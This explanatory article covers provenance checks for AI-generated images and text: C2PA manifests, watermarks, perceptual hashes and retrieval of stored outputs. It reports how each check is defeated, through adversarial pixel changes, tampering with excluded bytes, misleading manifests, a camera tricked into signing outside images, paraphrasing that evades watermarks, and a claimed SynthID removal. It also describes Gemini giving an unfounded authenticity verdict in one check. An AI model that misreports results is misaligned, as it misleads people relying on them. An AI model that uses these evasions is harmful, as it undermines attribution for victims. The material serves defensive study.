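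A robust version signs an embedding of the image and hides both the embedding and the signature in the image with an ordinary image watermark. The verifier extracts them, checks the signature, and compares the signed embedding with a new embedding of the image it received. This provably works if the watermark can carry enough data and nobody can find two different-looking images with close embeddings.

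The first condition looked achievable to the researchers. TrustMark, the public watermark they considered, carried at most 200 bits and a compact signature needs 384 or more, but a developer could store the data in an online database and hide only a reference in the image. The second condition failed in their tests. SSCD, a model built to recognize copies of images, separated edited copies from unrelated pictures almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.986. The researchers then changed each color value by at most 4 steps out of 255, choosing the changes to mislead the model. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.057, which means the model nearly always scored unrelated pictures as more alike than two copies of the same picture.

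A public check makes this attack easy, because the forger can run the embedding model on his own computer. Better models were somewhat more resistant, which gave the researchers some hope, but all the models they tested could be broken efficiently.

Lin and colleagues reply that the weakness is in the embedding and that replacing it with a property-preserving hash would rule out such collisions. They concede that the Hamming version of the hash isn't very suitable for pictures. One recent construction works for Euclidean distance between lists of numbers, such as pixel values, but it rests on a new assumption and may take too much computation for real images.

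Even if a hash of this kind were efficient enough to use, it would still be unclear how it should measure similarity. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can produce a large pixel distance even though the result looks the same to a viewer, while altering the number on a speed-limit sign can produce a very small one.

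## Content Credentials: signed metadata bound to a file

Companies that label AI images today mostly sign the exact file, which avoids having to decide whether two pictures are close. Some also add a watermark that survives changes. The signed metadata usually follows Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

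### How software builds and checks a manifest

Suppose a clinic asks ChatGPT for a poster that reads "Take one tablet a day" and downloads it as a JPEG file. The file contains a manifest, the signed block of statements that makes up Content Credential. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out how software builds one. In version 2.3, from December 2025, the steps are roughly these:

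1. The software writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One lists actions, here that a generative model created the image. Another may hold a thumbnail.
2. It hashes the file and puts the result in another assertion, the hard binding.
3. It hashes every assertion and lists those hashes in one record, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the developer's secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner.
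5. If it can, it gets a timestamp from an independent authority, which countersigns the signature with the date.
6. It embeds the manifest in the file.

If a forger changes "one" to "four" in the picture, the file no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If he replaces that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If he updates the claim to match, the signature no longer verifies, and he can't make a new one without OpenAI's key. He can sign the altered picture with his own key, but the signature won't be OpenAI's.

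A validator recalculates the hashes, tests the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. The blogger Sean Goedecke counted 26 certificates on the list. If a manifest passes every other test but its certificate doesn't trace back to the list, it is valid but not trusted.

Under C2PA, the signer vouches only for the assertions in the manifest that the software lists as created by the signer. Anything a user typed in belongs on a separate list. The file hash may also cover ordinary photo metadata, such as a GPS location, but the signer doesn't vouch for the location unless it copies it into one of its own assertions.

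Certificates expire, and authorities sometimes revoke them early, for instance after the signing key is stolen. A manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when either happens. With a timestamp, a validator can establish that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

### Bytes that the hash leaves out

The file hash can't cover the manifest, because the manifest contains the hash. The software therefore leaves a gap, called an exclusion range. Say that the poster has 2,000,000 bytes and that the manifest takes up 30,000 of them, starting at byte 20. The hard binding is then

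$$h = H(b_{0 \ldots 19} \,\|\, b_{30{,}020 \ldots 1{,}999{,}999})$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $b$ stands for the file's bytes and $\|$ joins two stretches of them. The assertion stores the start and length of the gap, so that a validator can skip the same bytes.

Most of the data in the gap is protected in another way, because the claim contains the hashes of the assertions and the signature covers the claim. The padding bytes are not protected. C2PA requires the software to make sure that changes to excluded bytes can't affect how other programs interpret the file.

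The standard also allows gaps elsewhere, for example around ordinary metadata, and a validator reports these with an informational note. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which put the GPS location in an excluded range. They changed the location in a signed photograph, and a validator on C2PA's list of conforming products displayed the false location without detecting the change. Under C2PA's rules, Google had not vouched for that location, but a person looking at the validator's screen would be unlikely to know that.

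### One poster, checked at each step

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In May 2026 it also started adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, which is embedded in the pixels. OpenAI's public checking website shows which of these signals a file contains.

The version for programmers, which OpenAI's *Content provenance* documents, returns a separate result for each signal and no overall verdict. The C2PA result is "detected" only if a trusted or valid manifest names OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation action. By those rules, the poster would get roughly these results:

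| Stage | C2PA result | SynthID result |
|---|---|---|
| Original download | Detected, trusted, issued by OpenAI | Detected |
| "One" changed to "four" in an editor that supports Content Credentials | Probably not detected, because the editor's maker is now the issuer | Probably detected |
| Same change in a program that leaves the old manifest in place | Not detected, manifest invalid | Probably detected |
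| Screenshot of the altered poster | Not detected, no manifest | Probably detected |
| Upload to a site that strips metadata and compresses the picture | Not detected, no manifest | Detected if the watermark survives |

An editor that supports the standard treats the original poster as an ingredient. It validates the old manifest, stores that manifest and the validation result in the new file, and signs a new manifest with a record of the edit and a new hard binding. A validator that displays the whole history would show that OpenAI's model created the picture and that somebody then changed it. The validator could no longer check OpenAI's hash, because the original file is gone and C2PA checks the hard binding only in the newest manifest. But if the old manifest includes a thumbnail, the thumbnail still shows "one tablet", and OpenAI's signature covers it.

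The screenshot has lost all of this. Only the watermark remains, and it links the picture to OpenAI but carries no information about the number of tablets. The drug answer had the same problem in text.

OpenAI's documentation gives an example of the opposite mismatch, in which an image has a trusted manifest but no detectable watermark. An unedited image from 2025 would fit this description because OpenAI had not yet started adding SynthID. When the checker finds neither signal, OpenAI draws no conclusion. Somebody may have stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark, or the image may come from an older OpenAI model or another company's model.

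### Soft bindings and durable credentials

A lost manifest can sometimes be recovered if the developer keeps a copy in a searchable repository, because a soft binding can link a changed picture back to that copy. The soft binding is either a watermark, which can carry an identifier, or a perceptual hash, which matches similar pictures. C2PA calls a credential durable if at least one soft binding can be used to find it. A checker could retrieve the original manifest, compare its thumbnail with the screenshot and see that the number was changed. OpenAI's documentation describes a SynthID result that may include the model and the time of generation, but it doesn't describe a step that fetches a stored manifest.

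Every standard manifest must have exactly one hard binding and may have any number of soft ones, but C2PA forbids using a soft binding as the hard one. A hard binding matches a single file, "not even other assets derived from it", while a soft binding is designed to match the original, a compressed copy and the altered poster with "four" on it. If a soft match were enough, the altered poster would verify under OpenAI's signature. A forger could also copy the watermark onto an unrelated picture, which would then inherit the manifest.

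A manifest retrieved through a soft binding therefore points to a probable original, and a person still has to compare the file with that original. It serves much the same purpose as the recoverable watermark in the Lin paper, except that the original comes from a database. If the developer runs the database, an accuser depends on the developer to keep the entry.

Version 2.3 also lets software embed a manifest in plain text as a run of invisible Unicode characters. The chatbot's drug answer could carry one, but retyping the answer would remove the manifest. So would any program that deletes invisible characters, as the Cocktail detector does before scoring a text.

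### When the metadata and the watermark disagree

A manifest can be intact and still omit that a model made the image. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark that hides 256 bits in each image. They then signed every image in two ways. One manifest stated that a model had created the image, while the other listed only an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and had no source type.

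All 500 images with the misleading manifest passed the signature check, and the detector still read 99.9% of the watermark's bits on average. The researchers uploaded both versions of one picture to the public Content Credentials Verify website, which displayed the honestly signed version as AI-generated and the misleadingly signed version as human-edited. The site's only warning for either version was about the signer, because the researchers had made their own certificate.

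Nemecek and colleagues write that the standard permits this omission, which seems a little too strong. C2PA's guidance for implementers requires every standard manifest to include an action for either creating content or opening an existing file, and requires a source type for created content. The misleading manifest recorded only an edit, so it apparently broke the rule, but Verify didn't flag it. Still, an editing program could produce nearly the same result within the rules. If somebody strips the metadata from an AI image and opens it in the program, the program can accurately record that it opened a file of unknown origin, and it isn't required to look for a watermark.

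The researchers propose checking both signals together and flagging any image that has a detectable watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. This sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including images they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The test was easy, though, because marked and unmarked images scored far apart. An unmarked image matches about 128 of the watermark's 256 bits by chance, give or take 8, and the detector's threshold was 192. The most damaged marked image still matched about 90%. A weaker watermark could be lost, leaving only the misleading manifest, and the joint check would then pass the image.

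The check also doesn't show which signal is misleading. The picture may be AI-made and edited by someone who didn't disclose that, or it may be a genuine photograph with a forged watermark added. In the second case, the developer would want the photographer's signed camera file to support its denial.

### How Microsoft rates the combinations

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, rate signed metadata, watermarks and perceptual hashes (which they call fingerprints) alone and together. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has a stake in the outcome. These are some of the ratings:

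| Signals | Resists forgery | Survives removal by platforms | Can give a high-confidence result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Yes | No | Yes |
| Watermark | No | Yes | No |
| Fingerprint | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Metadata and watermark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No combination got a mark for resisting deliberate removal, and the researchers expect that attackers such as governments can defeat all three signals.

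They also listed 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from the three signals after various edits, errors and attacks. Only 20 justified high confidence, and these fall into two situations: the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Both depend on the hard binding, so a watermark produces a high-confidence result only when a file has lost its manifest but its content is unchanged. Neither the altered poster nor a screenshot of the genuine one would qualify.

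Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider displaying only high-confidence results, and that companies give the weaker ones to forensic investigators. OpenAI's public page, by contrast, reports a SynthID match even when there is no manifest. That makes it more useful to a patient with a screenshot, but also to someone who has altered the screenshot.

In one attack in the report, somebody uses an AI tool to erase a trivial detail from a genuine news photograph and, without forging anything, gets a credential that truthfully records the AI edit. A crude checker then labels the whole photograph as AI, and anyone the photograph embarrasses can dismiss it. Young and colleagues suggest showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the edited region, so that viewers can judge how much the edit matters.

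Their high-confidence rating also assumes that the software creates and signs the file on a secure online service. On an ordinary computer, the owner can tamper with the program that writes the assertions, and a valid signature will then cover false ones.

### The Nikon certificates

Nikon's Z6III camera shows how this can happen without anyone stealing a key. In August 2025 a firmware update let the camera sign its photographs. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make it sign a picture from another camera that lacked the feature. He copied the raw file onto the memory card and used the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode to combine it with a black frame. The Z6III then signed the result as its own photograph (heise online, *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*).

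Horshack then did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He encoded it in Nikon's raw format, and the camera signed an exact digital copy. The signature was genuine and the hash matched, but they falsely implied that the camera had photographed the scene.

Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, and that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof, as Horshack did. Cameras that didn't connect to Nikon's cloud service could still sign new pictures.

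Common validators still accepted the pug image because they didn't check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed validation, as they should. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's Inspect tool reported one of his images as valid, while another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool reported the revocation.

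An AI developer could face the same problem if somebody tricked its signing service into signing an outside picture, which would then carry a false attribution that passed every test. Revoking the certificate would be the right response, but it could also invalidate the proof on genuine outputs, including any that an accuser was relying on. A trusted timestamp and a stored record that the certificate was valid when the output was signed would protect the accuser, unless the developer said, as Nikon in effect did, that it could not vouch for anything from that period.

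### The 2026 critique and C2PA's answers

According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the C2PA standard's only security claims are that conforming validators should detect tampering with the credential and changes to the file outside the exclusion range. The researchers argue that any such system also needs three things that C2PA doesn't promise: the signer and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators with the same rules and trust lists should reach the same result, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable.

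They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five. Their argument relies mostly on revocation. The standard makes the revocation check optional, partly to protect privacy, and a validator that skips it still conforms. Someone with a stolen key can then sign any statement about any file, so neither of the two claims holds. The argument is sound, but it requires a stolen key or a tricked device. Without either, the hashes and signatures work as intended. According to a UMBC notice for an earlier talk by Golaszewski, C2PA does make its assertions tamper-evident, but that goal is insufficient.

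The timestamp problem is different because exploiting it doesn't require a key. The timestamp authority countersigns the developer's signature, but nothing the developer signed refers to the timestamp, so anyone can remove it and get another. An honest authority stamps the current time, so a replacement can make a picture look newer than it is but not older. For example, an old disaster photograph could appear to be from today. In a dispute over an AI image, a replaced timestamp could make a genuine signature look as if it was made after the certificate expired.

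Expiry alone can make validation fail. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Lawsuits often last longer than that, so evidence could stop validating before a case ends. The researchers also criticize C2PA's product certification program for relying largely on companies' self-reports and not examining their code. They advise against relying on the system for journalism or legal evidence until C2PA fixes these problems.

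C2PA (2025) had answered earlier versions of several objections in September 2025. It said that somebody can add a timestamp later if the certificate is still valid, which would have helped Arizona. It recommended storing the certificate's status in the manifest, and treated faulty validators as implementation errors that its conformance program should catch. It also stressed that Content Credentials don't judge whether a statement is true. These answers deal reasonably well with expiry but not with revocation, since a program that skips the revocation check is still following the standard. The critics say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

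### What the signer can still deny

Now suppose ChatGPT wrote "Take four tablets a day" on the poster, the clinic printed it and a patient overdosed. The clinic still has the downloaded file, with a trusted manifest from OpenAI and a matching hash. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT wrote "four". The manifest contains a statement, signed with OpenAI's key, that a generative model created exactly this image, and nobody could have changed "one" to "four" afterwards without breaking the hash or the signature.

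OpenAI could still say that somebody had stolen its key or fooled its signing service, as Horshack fooled the camera. That is possible, but OpenAI would have to explain why it hadn't revoked the certificate. More plausibly, it could say that the clinic had asked for "four tablets". C2PA allows but doesn't require a generator to record the prompt as an ingredient of the image, and a manifest without the prompt can't disprove that claim.

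The clinic might also have uploaded a finished poster and asked only for a new background. An accurate manifest would then list an edit to an existing image. The accuser needs to read the manifest's list of actions, because the public page checks only for signals that OpenAI's tools "processed" a file.

If the manifest in the clinic's copy fails validation, the evidence is much weaker. OpenAI is right to tell users not to treat an invalid manifest as reliable evidence, since anyone can move a manifest from one file to another. The signature on the claim may still be valid, along with a thumbnail of the image OpenAI originally signed. That would show that OpenAI made some poster with "four" on it, but a person would have to judge whether the clinic's poster was the same one.

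A missing manifest doesn't settle whether OpenAI's model was involved in making a picture. The file looks the same whether the clinic took a screenshot, a website stripped the metadata, or the model never generated or edited the picture. Anyone, including the person accused, can remove a manifest in seconds, so OpenAI can't use a missing one to deny involvement, and a photographer can't use it to show that a picture is real. Young and colleagues expect most files to lack a manifest until more cameras, editors and websites support the standard.

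## Perceptual hashes: matching a file to a stored record

When a picture has lost its manifest, its developer may still find the original in its own records. A search for an identical file fails once a website has compressed the picture, so the developer has to search for a similar one, which it can do by comparing perceptual hashes. C2PA accepts these hashes as soft bindings, and many people in the industry call them fingerprints.

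### From a picture to 64 bits

One of the simplest image hashes takes three steps:

1. Shrink the picture to 8 by 8 pixels and convert it to shades of gray.
2. Calculate the average brightness of the 64 pixels.
3. Write a 1 for each pixel that is brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others.

The 64 bits roughly describe where the picture is light or dark. Compressing the clinic's poster changes most of the bytes in the file but hardly affects these 64 brightness values, so the compressed copy gets the same hash or one that differs by a bit or two. Changing "one" to "four" alters a few small letters, which probably vanish when the poster shrinks to 64 pixels, so the altered poster will probably match too.

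Software compares two hashes by their Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ. The developer sets a limit, and any pair at or below it counts as a match.

Companies use more elaborate hashes such as Facebook's PDQ, which measures the strength of 256 broad patterns of light and dark in a picture and sets one bit for each pattern according to whether it is stronger than the median. According to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), two random PDQ hashes should differ in 128 bits on average, and PDQ's designers treat a difference of 30 or fewer as a confident match. Newer methods compare embeddings of the pictures instead.

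A hash alone does not show who made a picture, since anyone can calculate one for any picture. It becomes evidence only when it closely matches a stored hash of a known output. A watermark needs no such store, because the mark is in the picture and the detector needs only the key. But a developer has to add a watermark before it releases a picture, whereas it can hash its whole archive years later. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials*, nobody can strip a fingerprint, such as a perceptual hash, from a file, because it is not stored there. The developer could also store a cryptographic hash of every output. A match would then be practically conclusive, but changing one pixel would prevent it.

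### Matches by chance

Two unrelated pictures can get similar hashes by luck. Suppose that each of the 64 bits is an independent coin toss and that the developer accepts a distance of 10 or less. The chance that an unrelated pair matches is the number of 64-bit strings within 10 changes of a given string, divided by the number of all 64-bit strings:

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{64}{i} \approx 10^{-8}$$

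If each record has a one in 100 million chance of a false match, a developer with a billion records will get about ten unrelated pictures from a single search. Lowering the limit to 5 would reduce this to about one chance match in 2,000 searches, but it would also miss more of the altered copies.

The bits of a real hash are correlated because neighboring parts of a photograph tend to look alike. A bright sky, which many photographs have, can turn the whole top row of the 8-by-8 grid into 1s. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million photographs. For Wavehash, a 64-bit hash, the distances had about twice the spread that independent bits would give. If these distances followed a bell curve, about one unrelated pair in 200 would differ by 10 bits or fewer, and a search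 of a billion records would return about five million unrelated pictures. In the collection, 5,527 photographs shared a single Wavehash value. PDQ did much better, with almost exactly the spread of independent bits.

Unrelated pictures also get more similar hashes when they share the same surroundings. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every photograph, the average distance between unrelated ones fell from 49% of the bits to 33% for Blockhash, another common method. Screenshots from the same phone app would probably also have more similar hashes, because they share the same bars at the top and bottom.

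### Tests on altered copies

A developer therefore has to measure error rates on real files. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, October 2026) reports such measurements for 35 fingerprinting methods. All three researchers work for a company that develops provenance software, though it made none of the methods they tested.

For images, the researchers built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from Amazon, altered 2,000 of them in 35 ways and searched the registry for each altered copy. They also searched for photographs that had never been in the registry, and used those results to set a threshold for each method. At that threshold, about one wrong comparison in ten million would pass, or about one false match per 100 searches of a registry this size. An altered copy counted as found only if the right original ranked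 first and passed the threshold.

The best method, which won a 2021 copy-detection contest, found 75.5% of the altered copies. SSCD, the copy-recognition model that Fairoze's group had fooled, found 71.2%. Both were trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use. DINOv2, a general image model licensed for commercial use, found 61.2% in its small version and 65.0% in a larger one. PDQ found 49.5%, and the ISCC, a code defined by an international standard, found 42.7%.

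These averages combine very different results for different kinds of change. Almost all the image methods worked well after compression, resizing and changes in brightness. The table shows harder cases. It gives the share of altered copies for which each method ranked the right original first, whether or not the match passed the threshold. Chromaprint and audfprint are conventional audio fingerprints, NMFP is a neural one for music, and CLAP is a model that captures the general character of a sound. vPDQ applies PDQ to video frames.

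| Change | Best results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|
| Image cropped to 70% of each side | SSCD 98%, small DINOv2 91% | ISCC 12%, PDQ 0% |
| Noise added to image | PDQ 100% | ISCC 52% |
| Image pasted at half size onto another photograph | Contest winner 58% | All perceptual hashes 0% |
| 5 seconds cut from a 30-second recording | Chromaprint 100%, NMFP 100% | ISCC 10% |
| Loud music mixed into recording | NMFP 91%, audfprint 88% | Chromaprint 27% |
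| Pitch raised by two semitones | CLAP 91% | NMFP 6%, Chromaprint 1% |
| Video cropped to half of each side | SSCD 98% | vPDQ 0% |

Screenshots were among the hardest images to match. When the researchers placed each picture in a screenshot template, the best method ranked the original first only 18% of the time. A single hash describes the whole screen, and the picture is only part of it. A patient with a screenshot could improve her chances of a match by cropping it to the edges of the poster, since most of the remaining changes would be mild.

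The audio and video tests had fewer recordings for setting thresholds, so the researchers aimed for a false match in 1% of searches. NMFP found 86% of the altered recordings and Chromaprint found 70%. The audio methods returned false matches in 0.8–1.9% of searches. The best video method found 65% of altered clips, but its false-match rate on new clips was 6.8%. Its threshold came from only 20 source clips, too few to estimate a 1% rate reliably.

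Near-copies in the registry affected the results more than the choice of method did. Amazon's catalogue, for example, has the same artwork on cases for several phones. For the main results, the researchers treated such versions as one item or left them out. When they counted every version as a separate item, the thresholds had to become much stricter, so no image method found more than 24% of the altered copies. An image generator's records would probably have the same problem, since people often ask for several versions of one picture.

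Kazempourradi and colleagues also watermarked the registered files and put the marked copies through the same changes. They could read the identifier in TrustMark, an open image watermark, from 62% of the altered images. The small DINOv2 matched 61%, including some that TrustMark missed, so together they covered 69%. For audio, Chromaprint matched 67%, while the researchers recovered the watermark's full identifier from only 24%. For video, the watermark check passed in 92% of cases and fingerprints added almost nothing, but the check only tested for an identifier that the researchers already expected.

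Watermark detectors can also produce false matches. TrustMark's detector reported a mark in 5.9–15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. None of those images contained the expected identifier, so checking the identifier removes these false matches. Watermarking also stopped 62% of images from matching their unmarked originals under the ISCC, so a developer that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should hash the version it releases.

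### Deliberate collisions

An attacker can also alter a picture so that its hash matches that of a different picture. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) showed that changes too small to see could produce such collisions in NeuralHash, which Apple designed to recognize known child sexual abuse images. Similar changes stopped true copies from matching. Yet of the six hashes that McKeown and Buchanan tested, NeuralHash seemed the least affected by ordinary edits such as crops and borders. A hash's performance on ordinary edits is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists attackers.

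The 2026 benchmark found the same gap in newer methods. Changing color values by at most 4 steps out of 255 made 87% of unrelated pictures the top match for a chosen record under the contest winner, and 60% under SSCD. The methods that were best at finding altered copies were the easiest to fool this way. Under PDQ, the attack worked on only 6% of pictures, even at 16 steps. Hiding registered pictures from PDQ was much easier, and changes of at most 8 steps stopped 97% of them from matching.

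An attacker might try to make a violent picture match a developer's record of a harmless one. This would fool only people who see the search result without the record, because the picture has to stay violent and anyone who compares the two will notice that they differ. C2PA's guidance warns that different content can share a soft binding, by error or through an attack, and recommends checking each match, for example by having a person look at the thumbnail in the manifest.

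The same guidance suggests using perceptual hashes to catch forged watermarks. A developer can put a picture's hash in its signed manifest. If somebody copies the watermark onto an unrelated picture, the watermark will lead a checker to the manifest, but the hash there won't match the picture. This check won't catch the altered poster, because its hash barely changes.

### What a match shows about a developer

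If the poster with "four tablets" matches a record at OpenAI, a checker can open the record and read the number of tablets in it. A watermark detection alone gives the checker nothing to compare the poster with.

When an edit is large, a system can find the right original but fail to confirm the match. Kazempourradi and colleagues edited up to a quarter of the area of registered photographs, and SSCD still ranked the right original first for 98% of them. But when the edit covered a quarter of the photograph, only 33% also passed the threshold for a match, compared with 99% when it covered 1%. A developer that reports only matches above its threshold would miss many originals that a person could recognize at a glance. Once the researchers had the original, software could line up the two pictures and mark where they differed. Replaced text was the easiest kind of edit to locate.

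Planting a false record is also harder than forging a watermark. A forger can add a watermark to a picture on his own computer, but he has to make the model output the picture or break into the developer's systems to get it into the developer's records. Like a watermark, a stored picture doesn't show what the user supplied.

The comparison is fair only if the developer searches thoroughly. Suppose the clinic asked for two versions of the poster, and the model wrote "one" on the first and "four" on the second. If the developer produces only the first, the clinic will appear to have altered the number. The developer would need to show every close match, and the accuser would need some reason to believe that none is missing. A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because the developer may have deleted the record, or the accuser's copy may be the kind of screenshot on which most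 methods fail.

### Searching for text

For text, the equivalent is to store every answer a model gives and search the store for one that resembles the disputed text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, after building a paraphrasing model that evaded the detectors they tried. They compared two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and the other on BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight.

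At a 1% false-positive rate, heavy paraphrasing cut detection of the green-list watermark from 100% to 55.8% on 300-token answers from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. A BM25 search of 3,000 stored answers still found 97.8% of the paraphrases at the same false-positive rate. Adding two other models' answers to the same questions made the search harder, and BM25 then found 95.2% of the paraphrases while embedding search found 75.4%. Even after heavy rewriting, the shared words apparently identify a particular answer better than its general meaning does.

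The method also worked on a store of 15 million texts, where it found 97.3% of paraphrases of book-like passages and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like ones. The Wikipedia figure had been 90.0% with one million texts. The researchers estimated that even at a conservative five million queries a day, a chatbot company would collect almost two billion entries in a year. They were optimistic about that scale but couldn't test it. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when given only their first 20 words, and the rate leveled off at around 50 words.

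*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports a later experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced retrieval accuracy by 75%. Watermarks may also be more robust than their earlier poor result suggests. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues found in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) that watermarks remained detectable even after people or machines had paraphrased the text.

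Someone trying to hide a source might paraphrase it five times, but a patient who writes down a chatbot's advice in her own words paraphrases it only once. If she wrote at least 50 words or so, a search of stored answers might well find the one she heard. A watermark would help only if her version kept enough of the chatbot's wording.

She would have trouble picking out her own answer. Thousands of people may have asked whether they can drink while taking the same drug, and the model may have given them nearly identical answers. Krishna and colleagues call these semantic collisions and expect them to be less of a problem for long texts. If one stored answer has "safe" and another has "dangerous", the disputed text will resemble both, and the closest match may come from a stranger's conversation. If every stored answer has "safe" and the developer's records are complete, the developer has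 a good argument that somebody changed the word.

Some matches will be text that a human wrote first. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, and the search would then wrongly attribute the passage to the model. The same could happen with a drug company's leaflet. The researchers suggest also searching the training data, and treating text found in both the training data and the stored records as probably memorized.

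A public search service would also expose private conversations, because somebody could submit guesses about a person and see which ones match. Krishna and colleagues would therefore limit access to trusted users, such as college teachers checking for cheating. The survey suggests that parties to a lawsuit might be able to request access to a company's database. Such access would help the patient more than a yes or no from the developer, because she could read the stored answers herself. But the request would cover only that company's records, and nobody keeps a central store of outputs from open models that people run on their own computers.

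## Disputed results from Google's SynthID image detector

SynthID, the invisible watermark in images from Google and OpenAI, can be checked without stored records and has become a common test for suspicious images. In 2026 journalists published several results that contradicted each other or the people who had posted the images. A false positive can attribute an image to a company whose model never touched it, and the error may not come from the watermark itself.

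### From pixels to an answer

SynthID-Text steers a model's choice of words, whereas SynthID for images changes the pixels of a finished picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes two neural networks. The encoder makes slight changes to the pixels, and the decoder scores how strongly any picture seems to be marked. The two are trained together so that the decoder can separate marked pictures from unmarked ones, even after cropping, compression or filters, while the training limits how visible the encoder's changes are. Because the encoder needs only the finished picture, Google can use one watermark for all its image models. By October 2025, Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames.

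The score still has to become a yes or a no. Gowal and colleagues favor comparing it with the scores of pictures whose status the company knows. If $k$ out of $n$ unmarked pictures score at least as high as the disputed one, they calculate

$$\rho_0 = \frac{1 + k}{n + 1}$$

If 9 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score that high, $\rho_0$ is 0.1%. A detector that answers "marked" only when $\rho_0$ is 0.1% or less will wrongly flag at most one in 1,000 unmarked pictures, as long as submitted pictures resemble those in the comparison set. A second set, of marked pictures, limits how often the detector calls a marked picture unmarked. When the two comparisons don't give a clear answer, the detector can abstain.

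The watermark can also hold a payload, a hidden message that can identify whose tool made the picture. In tests of SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, the payload had 136 bits. The decoder read 99.6% of them correctly on average after ordinary changes, but only 89.5% after the harshest combinations, or about 14 wrong bits. Redundancy in the message can repair errors like these, but detecting the watermark and reading its payload are separate steps, and either can fail.

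According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini chatbot, a positive result means that Google's AI models created or edited "all or part" of the image. Google interprets a negative result as showing that its AI wasn't involved. That is too strong, since Google acknowledges on the same page that a mark may not survive many alterations. Google also says the result can be unclear when a picture is very simple or an edit is very small.

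On October 7, 2026, Google opened a standalone website to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presented the site as covering Google's tools and those of industry partners. The partners at launch were OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The screenshot in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) reads "This media was made with Google AI". This wording drops "part" and "edited", so it would mislead anyone who saw it above a retouched photograph.

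### One White House picture, three answers

On January 22, 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes the results reporters got when they followed Google's instructions and asked Gemini to check for SynthID.

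The Intercept's reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version to Gemini. It answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on these answers. A few hours later, a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company couldn't reproduce the result and asked whether they could. In their second check, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the White House picture authentic and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, although that picture shows her in tears. In a third check less than an hour later, Gemini answered that, according to SynthID, the image was not made with Google's AI.

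Only the first and third answers are presented as watermark test results, so the evidence about the detector is one positive and one negative for the same picture. The second looks like the chatbot's own guess.

No one disputed that the picture had been doctored. The White House replied that "the memes will continue", and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said she hadn't cried. It was unclear whether the doctoring had involved Google's AI. If it had, the third check missed a real mark, and if not, the first check falsely attributed the picture to Google. The reporters couldn't test for the mark independently, and they hadn't saved the exact wording of their first prompt. They gave Google the files and details of their queries so that it could search its logs, but the company never explained the discrepancy.

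### A claim that an outsider could add the mark

In April, a developer who goes by Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark and shown how to strip it from generated pictures or insert it into others. Weatherbed (2026) reported the claim in The Verge article *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, along with Google's position that it was untrue. A Google spokesperson said the tool can't "systematically remove SynthID watermarks". The quoted denial doesn't cover insertion, which could be used to frame a company.

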